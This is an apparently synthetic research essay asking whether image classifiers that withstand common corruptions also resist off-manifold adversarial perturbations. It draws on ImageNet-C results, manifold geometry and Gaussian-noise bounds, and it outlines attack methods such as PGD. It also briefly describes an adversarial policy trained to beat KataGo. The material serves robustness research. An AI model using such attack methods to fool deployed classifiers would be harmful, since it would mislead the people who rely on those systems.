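# Does robustness to image corruptions protect vision models from off-manifold adversarial noise?

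## Corruptions, adversarial perturbations and the argument that connects them

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Classifiers that do well on clean photographs often do worse when the photographs contain noise, blur, fog or compression artefacts. Researchers call these changes corruptions, and nobody designs them with a particular model in mind. An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to make one particular model err. It can make the model mislabel a picture even when a person doesn't notice the change.

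Natural images seem to fill only a thin sheet within the space of possible pixel values, and both corruptions and adversarial perturbations seem to push images off that sheet. If a network stays accurate on noisy and foggy images because it has learned to ignore such pushes, it may also ignore adversarial ones.

### Images as points in pixel space

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three per pixel, which researchers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is much larger and is usually used with 1,000 classes. Its standard input is 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Each image is therefore a point in a space with one dimension per number, and changing the image moves the point.

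The classifier computes a score for each class at every point of this pixel space and outputs the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the surface where the two highest scores tie. If an image is close to that surface, a short move in the right direction changes its predicted class.

The input gradient gives the direction in which the model's output changes fastest and the rate of change. Computing it takes little work. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum essay on adversarial examples, explains that attackers can work out how to adjust an image's pixels to increase a network's error with the same calculation developers use to adjust its parameters to reduce that error. Over short distances the output is roughly linear in the input, so a step along the gradient changes the output about as much as any step of that length can, while a step at right angles to the gradient hardly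 changes it.

### An average and a worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced the ImageNet-C test set of corrupted photographs, defined corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\,\big(\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x))=y)\big)$$

Here *f* is the classifier, *x* is an image with correct label *y*, drawn from the dataset's distribution *D*, and *c* is a corruption drawn from a set *C*. In words: pick a corruption at random, about as often as it turns up in the world, apply it to a random image, and record how often the classifier is right. Against this they set a common formulation of adversarial robustness,

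$$\min_{\delta\,:\,\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\,f(x+\delta)=y\,\big]$$

in which the probability again runs over labelled images drawn from *D*, δ is a perturbation added to the image and *b* is a small budget for its size. A minimum over perturbations has replaced the average over corruptions.

Read literally, the second formula allows the attacker only one perturbation for the whole dataset, because the minimum is outside the probability. The usual test is harsher because it lets the attacker choose a different perturbation for each image. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define robust accuracy this way, as the fraction of test images for which no perturbation within the size limit produces a wrong label. One standard network in their experiments, a WideResNet-28-10, labels 94.78% of clean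 CIFAR-10 test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%.

The size of a perturbation is measured with a norm. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. All perturbations up to a given size form a norm ball, which is round under L2 and a cube under L-infinity. For CIFAR-10, the most common limit is 8/255 in L-infinity, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Changing all 3,072 values by that amount moves the image an L2 distance of 1.74, whereas two random points in the same pixel space are typically about 22.6 apart.

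Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, takes many small steps in the direction that raises the classifier's error. Whenever a step leaves the norm ball, PGD moves the perturbation back to the ball's edge. AutoAttack runs several strong attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. The resulting accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the classifier on some of the images counted as robust.

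### The natural image manifold

Nearly every point in pixel space is an image that looks like television static. Photographs are rare, and they vary in a limited number of ways, such as when the object turns, the light changes or the camera moves closer. Researchers therefore commonly assume that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a smooth and possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than pixel space.

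The manifold's dimension is uncertain. For single classes of CIFAR-10, Salvatore and colleagues estimated about 10 from how pixel variance spreads across directions, and about 20 from the distances between each image and its two nearest neighbours. They also got roughly 20 for single ImageNet classes, even though those images are far larger. The nearest-neighbour method underestimates the dimension unless the number of sample images grows exponentially with it, so the true figure may well be above 20.

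The tangent space at an image on the manifold is the flat space that touches the manifold at that point. It contains every direction in which a very short move stays on the manifold. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, write P for the matrix that projects a vector onto this space. Any perturbation *u* then splits into an on-manifold part, P*u*, and an off-manifold part, *u* − P*u*. The two parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of *u*. On a curved manifold the split makes sense only for short moves, so it suits adversarial perturbations, which are short by definition, better than corruptions such as fog.

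Random noise makes a useful example. Take a 20-dimensional manifold in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, and add to every colour value an independent random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Noise of this kind, Gaussian noise, has no preferred direction, so one may turn the coordinate axes until the first 20 span the tangent space without altering the statistics of the noise. Each axis carries an expected squared length of σ². The total is 3,072σ², and 20σ² of it lies on the manifold:

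$$\frac{20\,\sigma^2}{3072\,\sigma^2}\approx 0.0065$$

On average, then, 0.65% of the noise's squared length is on-manifold and the rest is off-manifold. At ImageNet's resolution, the on-manifold share drops to about 0.013%. Even if the manifold had 200 dimensions, the on-manifold share on CIFAR-10 would be only 6.5%, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact dimension.

The same arithmetic shows that the label "off-manifold" is not very informative. It covers 3,052 of the 3,072 independent directions, so it applies to almost any perturbation chosen without regard to the manifold. Two off-manifold perturbations can still be at right angles to each other.

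### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting protection runs as follows.

1. Corruptions move images off the natural image manifold.
2. A network that stays accurate on corrupted images has learned to discount off-manifold directions.
3. Adversarial noise is mostly off-manifold.
4. So the network discounts adversarial noise too.

No single publication appears to set out all four steps, on alignment forums or elsewhere. The steps come from different authors, who were mostly studying other questions.

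*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) comes closest to stating the claim about corruptions. It describes common corruptions as shifts in the distribution of images, or as a weak form of adversarial example confined to a smaller subspace. But a distribution can shift without leaving the manifold. Gaussian noise does move images off it, by the calculation above, but that calculation assumes noise with no preferred direction, so it doesn't apply to fog or changes in brightness. A photograph taken in fog is still a natural image. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) consider it extremely hard to decide whether a natural image is on the manifold, because different lenses distort pictures differently and compression leaves traces. Step 1 is therefore safest for noise and doubtful for some weather corruptions.

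The reasoning behind step 2 starts from the fact that ordinary training does not determine how a classifier behaves off the manifold. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds* (Li, Cheng and colleagues) points out that if every training and test image lies on the manifold, adding a function that equals zero there to a classifier changes neither its training error nor its test accuracy. The original and modified classifiers may still behave quite differently off the manifold, and an attacker can exploit that. No number of clean photographs can determine this off-manifold behavior, but noisy ones might, because they are labeled and lie off the manifold.

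Srinivas and colleagues explain why training with noise should flatten the output off the manifold in particular. The noise penalises sensitivity equally in every direction. But the network's output must vary along the manifold to tell the classes apart, which counteracts the penalty there but has little effect elsewhere. As a result, the output changes less for off-manifold perturbations than for on-manifold ones, which they call off-manifold robustness. Their explanation covers networks trained to be robust. Step 2 reasons in the opposite direction, from good accuracy on corrupted images to a flattened output, but a network could reach the same accuracy another way, for instance by learning what fog looks like.

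Step 3 has the longest history. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) call it the manifold assumption and say it was widely accepted but had little experimental support at the time. In their tests on small images, adversarial examples left the manifold almost at right angles. When they restricted the search to the manifold, they found adversarial examples there too. Ignoring every off-manifold change would not protect a network against those.

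The last step would follow if the discounting were complete. Li and colleagues describe this ideal case, in which the input gradient lies entirely within the tangent space and a small perturbation perpendicular to the manifold leaves the prediction unchanged. To approach it, they projected the training data onto its main directions of variation and added random noise in the remaining ones. The average L2 length of the perturbation an attacker needed grew two- to threefold, so the models were clearly more robust but still far from immune.

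Kindermans and Staats come closest to the argument as a whole, and they tested it under conditions that favour it. Their Squiggles dataset contains images of computer-drawn curves, and the classifier must decide whether each curve crosses itself. Because a known formula generates every image, they could say with confidence what lies on the manifold. After training on 66 million images, a network reached 98.75% accuracy, but a PGD attack with an L2 budget of 0.15 reduced its accuracy to 12.86%. They then trained a network with Gaussian noise added to the pixels, which they describe as inflating the manifold like a balloon. That network was 92.84% accurate under the same attack.

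This result strongly supports the idea that learning to cope with noise can defeat most adversarial perturbations, but it comes from a setting with unlimited, perfectly labelled data and images of only 60 by 60 pixels. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the resolution, and doubled the attack's budget to keep the change per pixel the same, accuracy under attack fell to 88.52%. They acknowledge that noise training had protected networks much less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When they split the attacks that still worked against the noise-trained network into on- and off-manifold parts, the off-manifold part accounted for most of the effect. The network gave little weight to off-manifold noise in general but was still vulnerable to particular off-manifold directions.

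### From average to worst case

The argument is weakest between steps 2 and 4, where the meaning of "discount" shifts. Accuracy on corrupted images shows at most that a network is insensitive to off-manifold changes on average, but protection against an attacker requires insensitivity to the worst of those changes.

A linear approximation shows roughly how large the gap is. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction typically has only 1/√3,072, or about 1/55, of its length along any fixed direction, including the gradient. Random noise therefore changes the output about 1/55 as much as an equally long perturbation that follows the gradient. Confining both the noise and the perturbation to off-manifold directions barely changes this ratio, because 3,052 dimensions remain. For example, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about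 5.5, and an attacker can match its typical effect with a perturbation of length 0.1. At ImageNet's resolution, the ratio is about 1/388.

Noise training can still protect a network despite this gap, by flattening the output until even the steepest off-manifold direction is harmless at small distances. It largely did so on the Squiggles images. But the training noise there had an average length of 4.8, about 32 times that of the perturbations it protected against, and PGD still did far more damage to the noise-trained network than random noise of equal length did.

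The research nonprofit FAR.AI observed in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that people working on AI safety had often held a similar hope for AI systems in general, expecting adversarial robustness to come by itself as systems became more capable. Its counterexample was KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo itself, and the opponent won 97% of its games. Go is very different from image classification, but the example shows that a system can play extremely well against ordinary opponents and still lose almost every game to one that has searched for a weakness. For an image classifier, the corresponding weakness would be a steep off-manifold direction that random corruptions almost never hit.

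## ImageNet-C and later tests of corruption robustness

Step 2 of the argument starts with a network that stays accurate on corrupted images. Researchers usually identify such networks by their ImageNet-C scores, so the step depends on what a good score reflects.

### How ImageNet-C works

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruption algorithms to the ImageNet validation photographs. Three add Gaussian noise, shot noise (which imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor) or impulse noise (which turns scattered pixels to extreme values). Four imitate the blur caused by a badly focused lens, frosted glass, a moving camera or a camera rushing towards the object. The four weather corruptions are snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness. The four digital corruptions are changes in contrast, elastic distortion of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each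 corruption has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent set for the CIFAR-10 test images.

Developers are supposed to use these images only for testing. They may train on other distortions and tune their methods on four extra corruptions, one per group. The rule exists because a network trained on one corruption often learns to handle little else. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur was not enough for networks to handle other types.

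The score for a single corruption *c* is the corruption error,

$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f)=\frac{E_c(f)}{E_c(\text{AlexNet})}$$

where *f* is the network under test and *E* is the share of images that a network mislabels under the corruption, averaged over the five severities. Some corruptions are much harder than others, and dividing by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012, puts them on a common scale. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

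Averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, AlexNet mislabels 88.6% of images. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that is still the usual baseline, has a corruption error of 80, so it mislabels about 0.80 × 88.6% = 70.9%. ResNet-50 also mislabels fewer clean photographs, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. The noise therefore raises ResNet-50's error rate by 47.0 percentage points and AlexNet's by 45.1. The ratio of these increases, 104%, is ResNet-50's relative corruption error, and by that measure it is slightly worse than AlexNet.

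The same held for the whole set. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but the relative mCE rose from 100 to 105.0. Networks had become better at recognising objects in general, but corruption increased their error by about as much as before. Some larger architectures improved on both measures. ResNeXt-101, a wider relative of ResNet, reached an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

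Hendrycks and Dietterich also released ImageNet-P, which contains short sequences of slightly changing images, such as a photograph that slides sideways one pixel at a time. The score measures how often the predicted label flips during a sequence. On a smaller version of this test, training a network with adversarial logit pairing, a defence against adversarial perturbations, reduced its flips by 41%. Other researchers had already broken this defence, so the network was still vulnerable to attack even though its predictions had become much steadier under ordinary changes.

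### How the scores improved

Most of the later gains came from data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the original images. AugMix applies random chains of simple operations, such as rotations, shears and colour changes, and blends the results into one picture. DeepAugment passes each image through a second network and distorts that network's internal representation, which produces odd but recognisable pictures. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie found in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that the two methods together reduced a ResNet-50's average error on ImageNet-C from 58.1% to 41.0%.

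Noise augmentation is simpler and matters more for the argument, because noise is the corruption that most clearly moves images off the manifold. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) followed every five passes through the clean training data with one pass in which every image had added noise. Gaussian noise lowered the mCE from 69.5 to 66.1 for a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and relates them to each other. The mCE still fell from 67.2 to 64.3 when the noise corruptions were left out of the average, so the training also helped against other corruptions. ResNet-50 improved less, by at most 1.8 points when noise was the only augmentation. These scores are comparable only with each other, since the baseline ResNet-50 has an mCE of 89.1 in this paper and 76.7 in the 2019 paper.

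Larger and more varied training data also helped. Of the networks that Mintun and colleagues tested, a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on a large collection of loosely labelled images had the lowest error on ImageNet-C, 38.1%, without relying mainly on augmentation. Increasing model size alone helps less. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) compared popular architectures in *Larger is not Better* and concluded that models above 100 million parameters gain negligible robustness for the extra computation.

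More recent results continue the trend. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an mCE of 53.6 for ConvNeXt-base, a modern convolutional network trained with strong augmentation, and 50.7 after adding the paper's own method. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy is close to that on clean images. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.54%, compared with 97.01% on clean images. The researchers trained on a mixture of real photographs and images from a diffusion model, restyled many of both to look like paintings, and added noise and other augmentations. According to the paper, the previous best was NoisyMix, which leads the CIFAR-10 corruption ranking on the RobustBench leaderboard with 92.78%. RobustBench ranks adversarial robustness separately. The leading models in that ranking all use generated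 images, whereas the leaders in the corruption ranking rely on rule-based augmentation alone.

### Insensitivity or familiarity

A network could score well either because it has become insensitive to irrelevant changes in general, as step 2 requires, or because its training included images that happen to resemble the test corruptions.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues supports the first explanation, at least in part. They took a trained ResNet-18 and measured how much each first-stage filter's output changed under a corruption, relative to the size of the change in the image. They then switched off either the more sensitive or the less sensitive half of the filters and retrained only the final layer on clean images. The networks that kept the less sensitive filters lost less accuracy on corrupted images across the 15 corruption types. Corruption robustness is therefore associated with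 lower sensitivity inside the network. But the experiment measured sensitivity only to the changes that corruptions produce, so it left almost every other direction in pixel space untested.

Mintun and colleagues found strong evidence that networks handle a corruption better when it resembles images they saw in training. They began with a small experiment in which they trained CIFAR-10 networks with one kind of augmentation each, never motion blur, and then tested them on motion blur. Networks trained on overlaid copies of shifted, sheared or rotated images did much better than the baseline, while those trained on colour changes did not improve. Overlaid shifted copies of a picture look much like a blurred picture.

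To test this more widely they needed a distance between an augmentation and a corruption. They used the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier, which turns each image into a list of features, and described any transformation *t* by the average shift it causes in those features:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

The hat marks the features of a single image. An augmentation scheme produces many different transformations, and the minimal sample distance is the distance from the average corruption to the nearest one of them:

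$$d(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

Here *A* is a large sample of transformations from the scheme *p_a*, and *p_c* is the distribution of the corruption. The formula uses a minimum because a few training examples similar to the corruption are enough to keep error low. When Mintun and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero.

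They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 512 schemes, one for every subset of nine basic operations, and compared the distances with the errors. For 12 of the 15 corruptions the rank correlation was above 0.6, so the closer the training images came to a corruption, the lower the error on it tended to be. Brightness was an exception. The result is correlational, but they also checked it by changing the test corruptions.

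### New corruptions

Mintun and colleagues designed a second test set, ImageNet-C-bar, to be unlike ImageNet-C. They wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that lay farthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space. They set the severities so that both sets would be about equally hard for a network with standard training. They fixed the selection method before looking at how any augmentation performed. The table gives average errors for ResNet-50, with the improvement over standard training in percentage points.

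| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| ANT (noise from a learned distribution) | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

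Every method lost part of its gain on the new corruptions. AugMix and DeepAugment kept more than half, which is good evidence that networks learn something general from them. The two noise methods kept the least, about an eighth for Patch Gaussian and two fifths for ANT. Networks whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as pretraining or architecture, did not consistently do worse on the new set, so the new corruptions are not simply harder.

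The errors on individual corruptions are stronger evidence against step 2. ANT reduced the error on "blue noise sample", a scatter of dark pixels, from 68.6% to 35.8%. Mintun and colleagues note that this corruption resembles impulse noise, despite the large distance their measure assigned to it. But ANT raised the error on plasma noise from 71.7% to 75.5% and on brown noise from 37.5% to 41.0%. Both form smoother, cloudier patterns. ANT's network came from its original developers and had different training settings, but Patch Gaussian, trained under the same settings as the baseline, also lost accuracy on both. If noise training taught a network to ignore off-manifold changes in general, it should have helped with all of these patterns, since none of them belongs in an ordinary photograph. The networks seem to have learned to ignore only particular kinds of noise.

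Siedel and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 support the same conclusion. They added patches of noise to training that already used random erasing, which blanks out parts of the training images, and they excluded every noise type that appears in the tests. This raised accuracy by 12.2 points on CIFAR-10-C but by only 3.0 on the C-bar version. Their best model scored 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C and 88.4% on the C-bar version, where a network with basic training scored 70.5%. A large part of the best model's robustness is therefore not specific to the original test.

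A third set, ImageNet-3DCC, makes the corruptions more realistic. Wang and colleagues describe it as having 12 types that account for the scene's geometry, including three-dimensional fog, blur from focusing too near or too far, and two directions of camera motion. Real fog hides a distant hill more than a nearby tree, an effect that a flat fog filter misses because it ignores distance. The set also includes low-light noise, flash and video compression.

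Yang and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on all three sets and measured an mCE of 76.7 on ImageNet-C, 79.4 on ImageNet-C-bar and 73.2 on ImageNet-3DCC. AugMix lowered these scores by 3.9, 4.6 and 2.9 points, so its gain was small but did not shrink on ImageNet-C-bar. Yang and colleagues' own method selects the filters that respond most steadily to corrupted images and fills the remaining places with flipped and shuffled copies. It lowered the three scores by 4.3, 1.2 and 1.9 points. Adding it to AugMix lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C by another 4.7 points but raised it on ImageNet-C-bar by 0.6. Even a method that selects directly for steadiness under corruption can therefore help much more on the familiar ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-C-bar.

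### Foundation models and vision-language models

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Duke University and Ant Group, examined six vision foundation models. Four belong to OpenAI's CLIP family, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and two to Meta's DINO v2 family, trained on 142 million unlabeled images. Such a model turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs use for classification or other tasks. The study covered nine perturbations: JPEG compression, brightness, contrast, defocus, elastic distortion, fog, frost, Gaussian noise and frosted glass.

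Liu and colleagues measured robustness without using labels. They applied each perturbation to an image at five evenly spaced strengths, computed the embeddings, and took the radius of the smallest ball that contained them all. The radius is at most 1, and it is 0 if the embedding never moves. For JPEG compression, the large DINO v2 model had an average radius of 0.038 and the CLIP model of the same size had 0.084. For defocus, DINO v2 had the larger radius, at 0.146 compared with 0.108 for CLIP. Vision transformers were steadier than ResNets of similar size throughout. Larger models were steadier in the DINO v2 family but generally less steady in the CLIP family.

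They also measured the effect on ImageNet accuracy. A classifier built on CLIP was 68.4% accurate on clean images. It lost 9.4 points under frosted glass, 8.3 under defocus, 7.0 under frost, 2.4 under Gaussian noise and 1.1 under contrast changes. A classifier built on the largest DINO v2 model started at 86.6% and lost at most 4.4 points, under defocus, and only 0.9 under Gaussian noise. For both classifiers, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew.

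Liu and colleagues conclude that the models are generally not robust. That seems harsh for losses this small, although the losses cannot be compared with ResNet-50's because the perturbation strengths differ from those in ImageNet-C. The straight-line relation is more useful for step 2, because it links steady accuracy to a steady representation. But the radius tracks one perturbation at a time from weak to strong, so it does not show how far a deliberately chosen change of the same size would move the embedding. The hundreds of millions of training images also probably include many that are blurred, foggy or heavily compressed, and a model trained on such images does not need a general rule for ignoring corruptions.

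Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, behave less predictably. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families on 49 types of image change. It applied 42 of them at three severities and the other seven, such as flips and colour inversion, either on or off, for a total of 133 settings per model. The questions came from two collections, MMBench and MMMU-Pro. MMBench is more informative about robustness because accuracy on it falls by an average of 46.7 points when the models get no image. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy falls by only 11.9 points, so the models can answer many of those questions from the text.

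Across the nine models in the main comparison, frosted-glass blur at the lowest severity lowered MMBench scores by 8.1 points, while a strong reduction in brightness lowered them by 1.6. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from enlarging and resampling the image and from elastic distortion. Severe noise and compression did less harm, with some differences between model families. Strong shot noise lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points and the Qwen models' by 5.1. Saxena and colleagues conclude that how bad an image looks is a weak guide to how hard it is for the model. The better evidence for this comes from within a single corruption, because comparing "low" blur with "high" darkening depends on how the two scales are set. The average damage from frosted-glass blur fell as its severity rose from low to medium to high.

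Turning the picture upside down lowered scores on MMBench by 10.3 points, more than 39 of the 42 other changes did at their highest severity. Part of that loss may be unavoidable, since a flip changes the correct answer to a question about what is above what. Still, an upside-down photograph is a sharp, clean image that any camera could take, and it lowered scores more than most heavy noise did. The models' errors evidently do not increase consistently with distance from the manifold. Saxena and colleagues suspect the cause is that most such models divide an image into patches. Resampling and distortion rearrange the contents of a patch, while noise and darkening leave them in place.

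### Which corruptions leave the manifold

Nearly all the corruptions in ImageNet-C have an everyday cause. Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute Gaussian noise to low light, impulse noise to bit errors, changes in brightness to daylight, and frost to ice on a lens or window. If the natural image manifold is the set of photographs that people take, much of ImageNet-C may lie on or near it.

Corruptions differ in how many dimensions they add to the set of natural images. Suppose that natural images fill a manifold of 20 dimensions. Brightness has one adjustable setting, so the set of all brightened and darkened photographs has at most 21. Defocus blur also has essentially one setting, the size of the blur. Corruptions like these may shift the manifold or add a dimension to it, but it remains low-dimensional. A network can learn where the corrupted images lie, as it does for any other kind of photograph,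 without its output becoming flat in the thousands of remaining directions. Fog is an intermediate case, because the cloud pattern is random but smooth, and a few broad features account for most of it.

Gaussian noise is off-manifold on any definition useful to the argument, even if grainy photographs count as natural. The noise changes each colour value in the image independently, so a manifold that included every possible pattern of grain would fill the whole pixel space, leaving nothing off-manifold. Frosted-glass blur is probably off-manifold too, since the algorithm shuffles nearby pixels at random. Mintun and colleagues found that this corruption behaved more like noise than like blur for the augmentations they compared.

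That leaves about four of the 15 corruptions that test a network in many off-manifold directions, and the mCE gives them no extra weight. Early progress on ImageNet-C came mostly on the other corruptions. ResNet-50's relative corruption error was 62 for brightness and 79 for fog, well below AlexNet's 100, but between 104 and 107 for the three kinds of noise and 126 for frosted glass. The accuracy lost to corruption had shrunk most on pictures that a photographer might take on a bright or foggy day, and had grown on the corruptions that most clearly leave the manifold.

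## Gaussian noise and the distance to the nearest error

The argument that robustness to corruptions protects against off-manifold adversarial noise is strongest for Gaussian noise. Nearly all Gaussian noise is off-manifold, and it favours no direction, so the share of noisy copies of an image that a network mislabels is evidence of how close the nearest error is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out how strong that evidence is. They concluded that adversarial examples are not surprisingly close to ordinary images, given how often networks err in noise.

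### The formula for a linear classifier

Suppose that the decision boundary is perfectly flat and that a correctly labelled image lies at distance *d* from it. Every point beyond the boundary is an error. Gaussian noise changes all the colour values at once, but only the part of it that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. However many dimensions the image has, that part is a single random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The error rate μ is the probability that this number exceeds *d*:

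$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from this distribution falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. When the error rate μ is below one half, Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative, so the distance is positive.

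If a classifier has an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, the formula puts its nearest error at a distance of about 0.23, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is about 24 times farther away, at 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5. The gap is this large because adding dimensions lengthens the noise but does not change the distance given by the formula. In three dimensions, with the same error rate and σ, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

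The distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as the error rate in noise falls. At σ = 0.1, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only increases the distance from 0.23 to 0.48. Ford and colleagues calculate that even for very heavy noise, with σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error was more than 5 away.

### The square root of the dimension

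Random noise in *n* dimensions must be about √*n* times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to reach the boundary, because typically only 1/√*n* of its length points towards the boundary. For CIFAR-10 this is the factor of about 55 given earlier. The factor in the worked example was about 24 (55 divided by 2.33) because a 1% error rate requires only the 1% of draws that go furthest towards the boundary to cross it, and these go at least 2.33 times as far as is typical.

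Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a more general version in *Robustness of classifiers*. Their attacker chooses the worst perturbation within a random *m*-dimensional subspace. The shortest successful perturbation is then about √(*n*/*m*) times as long as that of an unrestricted attacker. If *m* is 1% of *n*, it is only about ten times as long. The result also holds for curved boundaries, provided they are nearly flat at the scale of the perturbation.

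Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four networks for MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of all dimensions. The average length was within 10% of the prediction in every test, and within 4% for the two ImageNet networks. In one demonstration, they allowed only combinations of randomly shifted and scaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and found a pattern too faint to see that changed the predicted label. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) extended the square-root relationship to those two kinds of noise.

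Step 4 of the argument assumes that a network robust to off-manifold noise is also robust to off-manifold attacks. The theorem implies that staying off a 20-dimensional manifold would lengthen the perturbation an attacker needs by only about 0.3% (√(3,072/3,052) ≈ 1.003). That figure assumes that the boundary has no special relation to the manifold, but a trained network's boundary might well have one. With a flat boundary, however, an off-manifold perturbation would need to be ten times as long only if 99% of the squared length of the shortest path to the boundary lay along the manifold.

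Accuracy in Gaussian noise cannot show whether a network has achieved this. In the linear formula, the error rate depends on the distance to the boundary, not its direction relative to the manifold. Two linear classifiers with equal error rates in noise could have their nearest errors in different directions, one along the manifold and the other perpendicular to it, so good accuracy in noise is weaker evidence about step 2 than it seems.

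### How closely networks follow the formula

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with measurements. For CIFAR-10, they used a normally trained network, an adversarially trained one and one trained on noisy images. For ImageNet, they used Inception v3, a convolutional network, trained with and without noise. The strength of the training noise varied up to σ = 0.4.

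For each test image, they found the σ at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies. They then ran a PGD attack and recorded the distance to the nearest error it found. Finding the true nearest error is not feasible for networks of this size, so the recorded distance is an upper bound. The search stopped at an L2 distance of 1. Most of the recorded distances were close to 2.33σ, the linear prediction for a 1% error rate.

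Noise training and adversarial training each increased both the tolerated σ and the distance to the nearest error, but both lowered accuracy on fog and contrast changes. Noise training increased the tolerated σ more, and adversarial training increased the distance more. The adversarially trained network departed most from the formula, with errors farther away than its accuracy in noise would predict. Accuracy in noise therefore reflects only part of the improvement from adversarial training.

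Ford and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, and Inception v3 labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, which roughly agrees with the 0.189 found by an attack aimed at that label. But an attack free to choose any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, where the model labelled the panda an indri, a kind of lemur. If the boundary at that distance were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would fall on the wrong side. The linear approximation probably fails for this image in the direction an attacker would choose.

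### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

For images that are already noisy, the link is a theorem and needs no assumption about the network. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality concerns any set *E* of points, here the set of errors, that Gaussian noise around an image hits with probability μ below one half. It bounds the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest point of *E*:

$$\varepsilon^{*}(E)\le-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

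The right-hand side is the linear formula again because, for a given error rate, the fewest noisy copies lie near an error when the errors fill one side of a flat boundary. So if a network mislabels 1% of the copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error. No training method can change that without lowering the error rate in noise. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had earlier proved a related bound for a simple artificial dataset.

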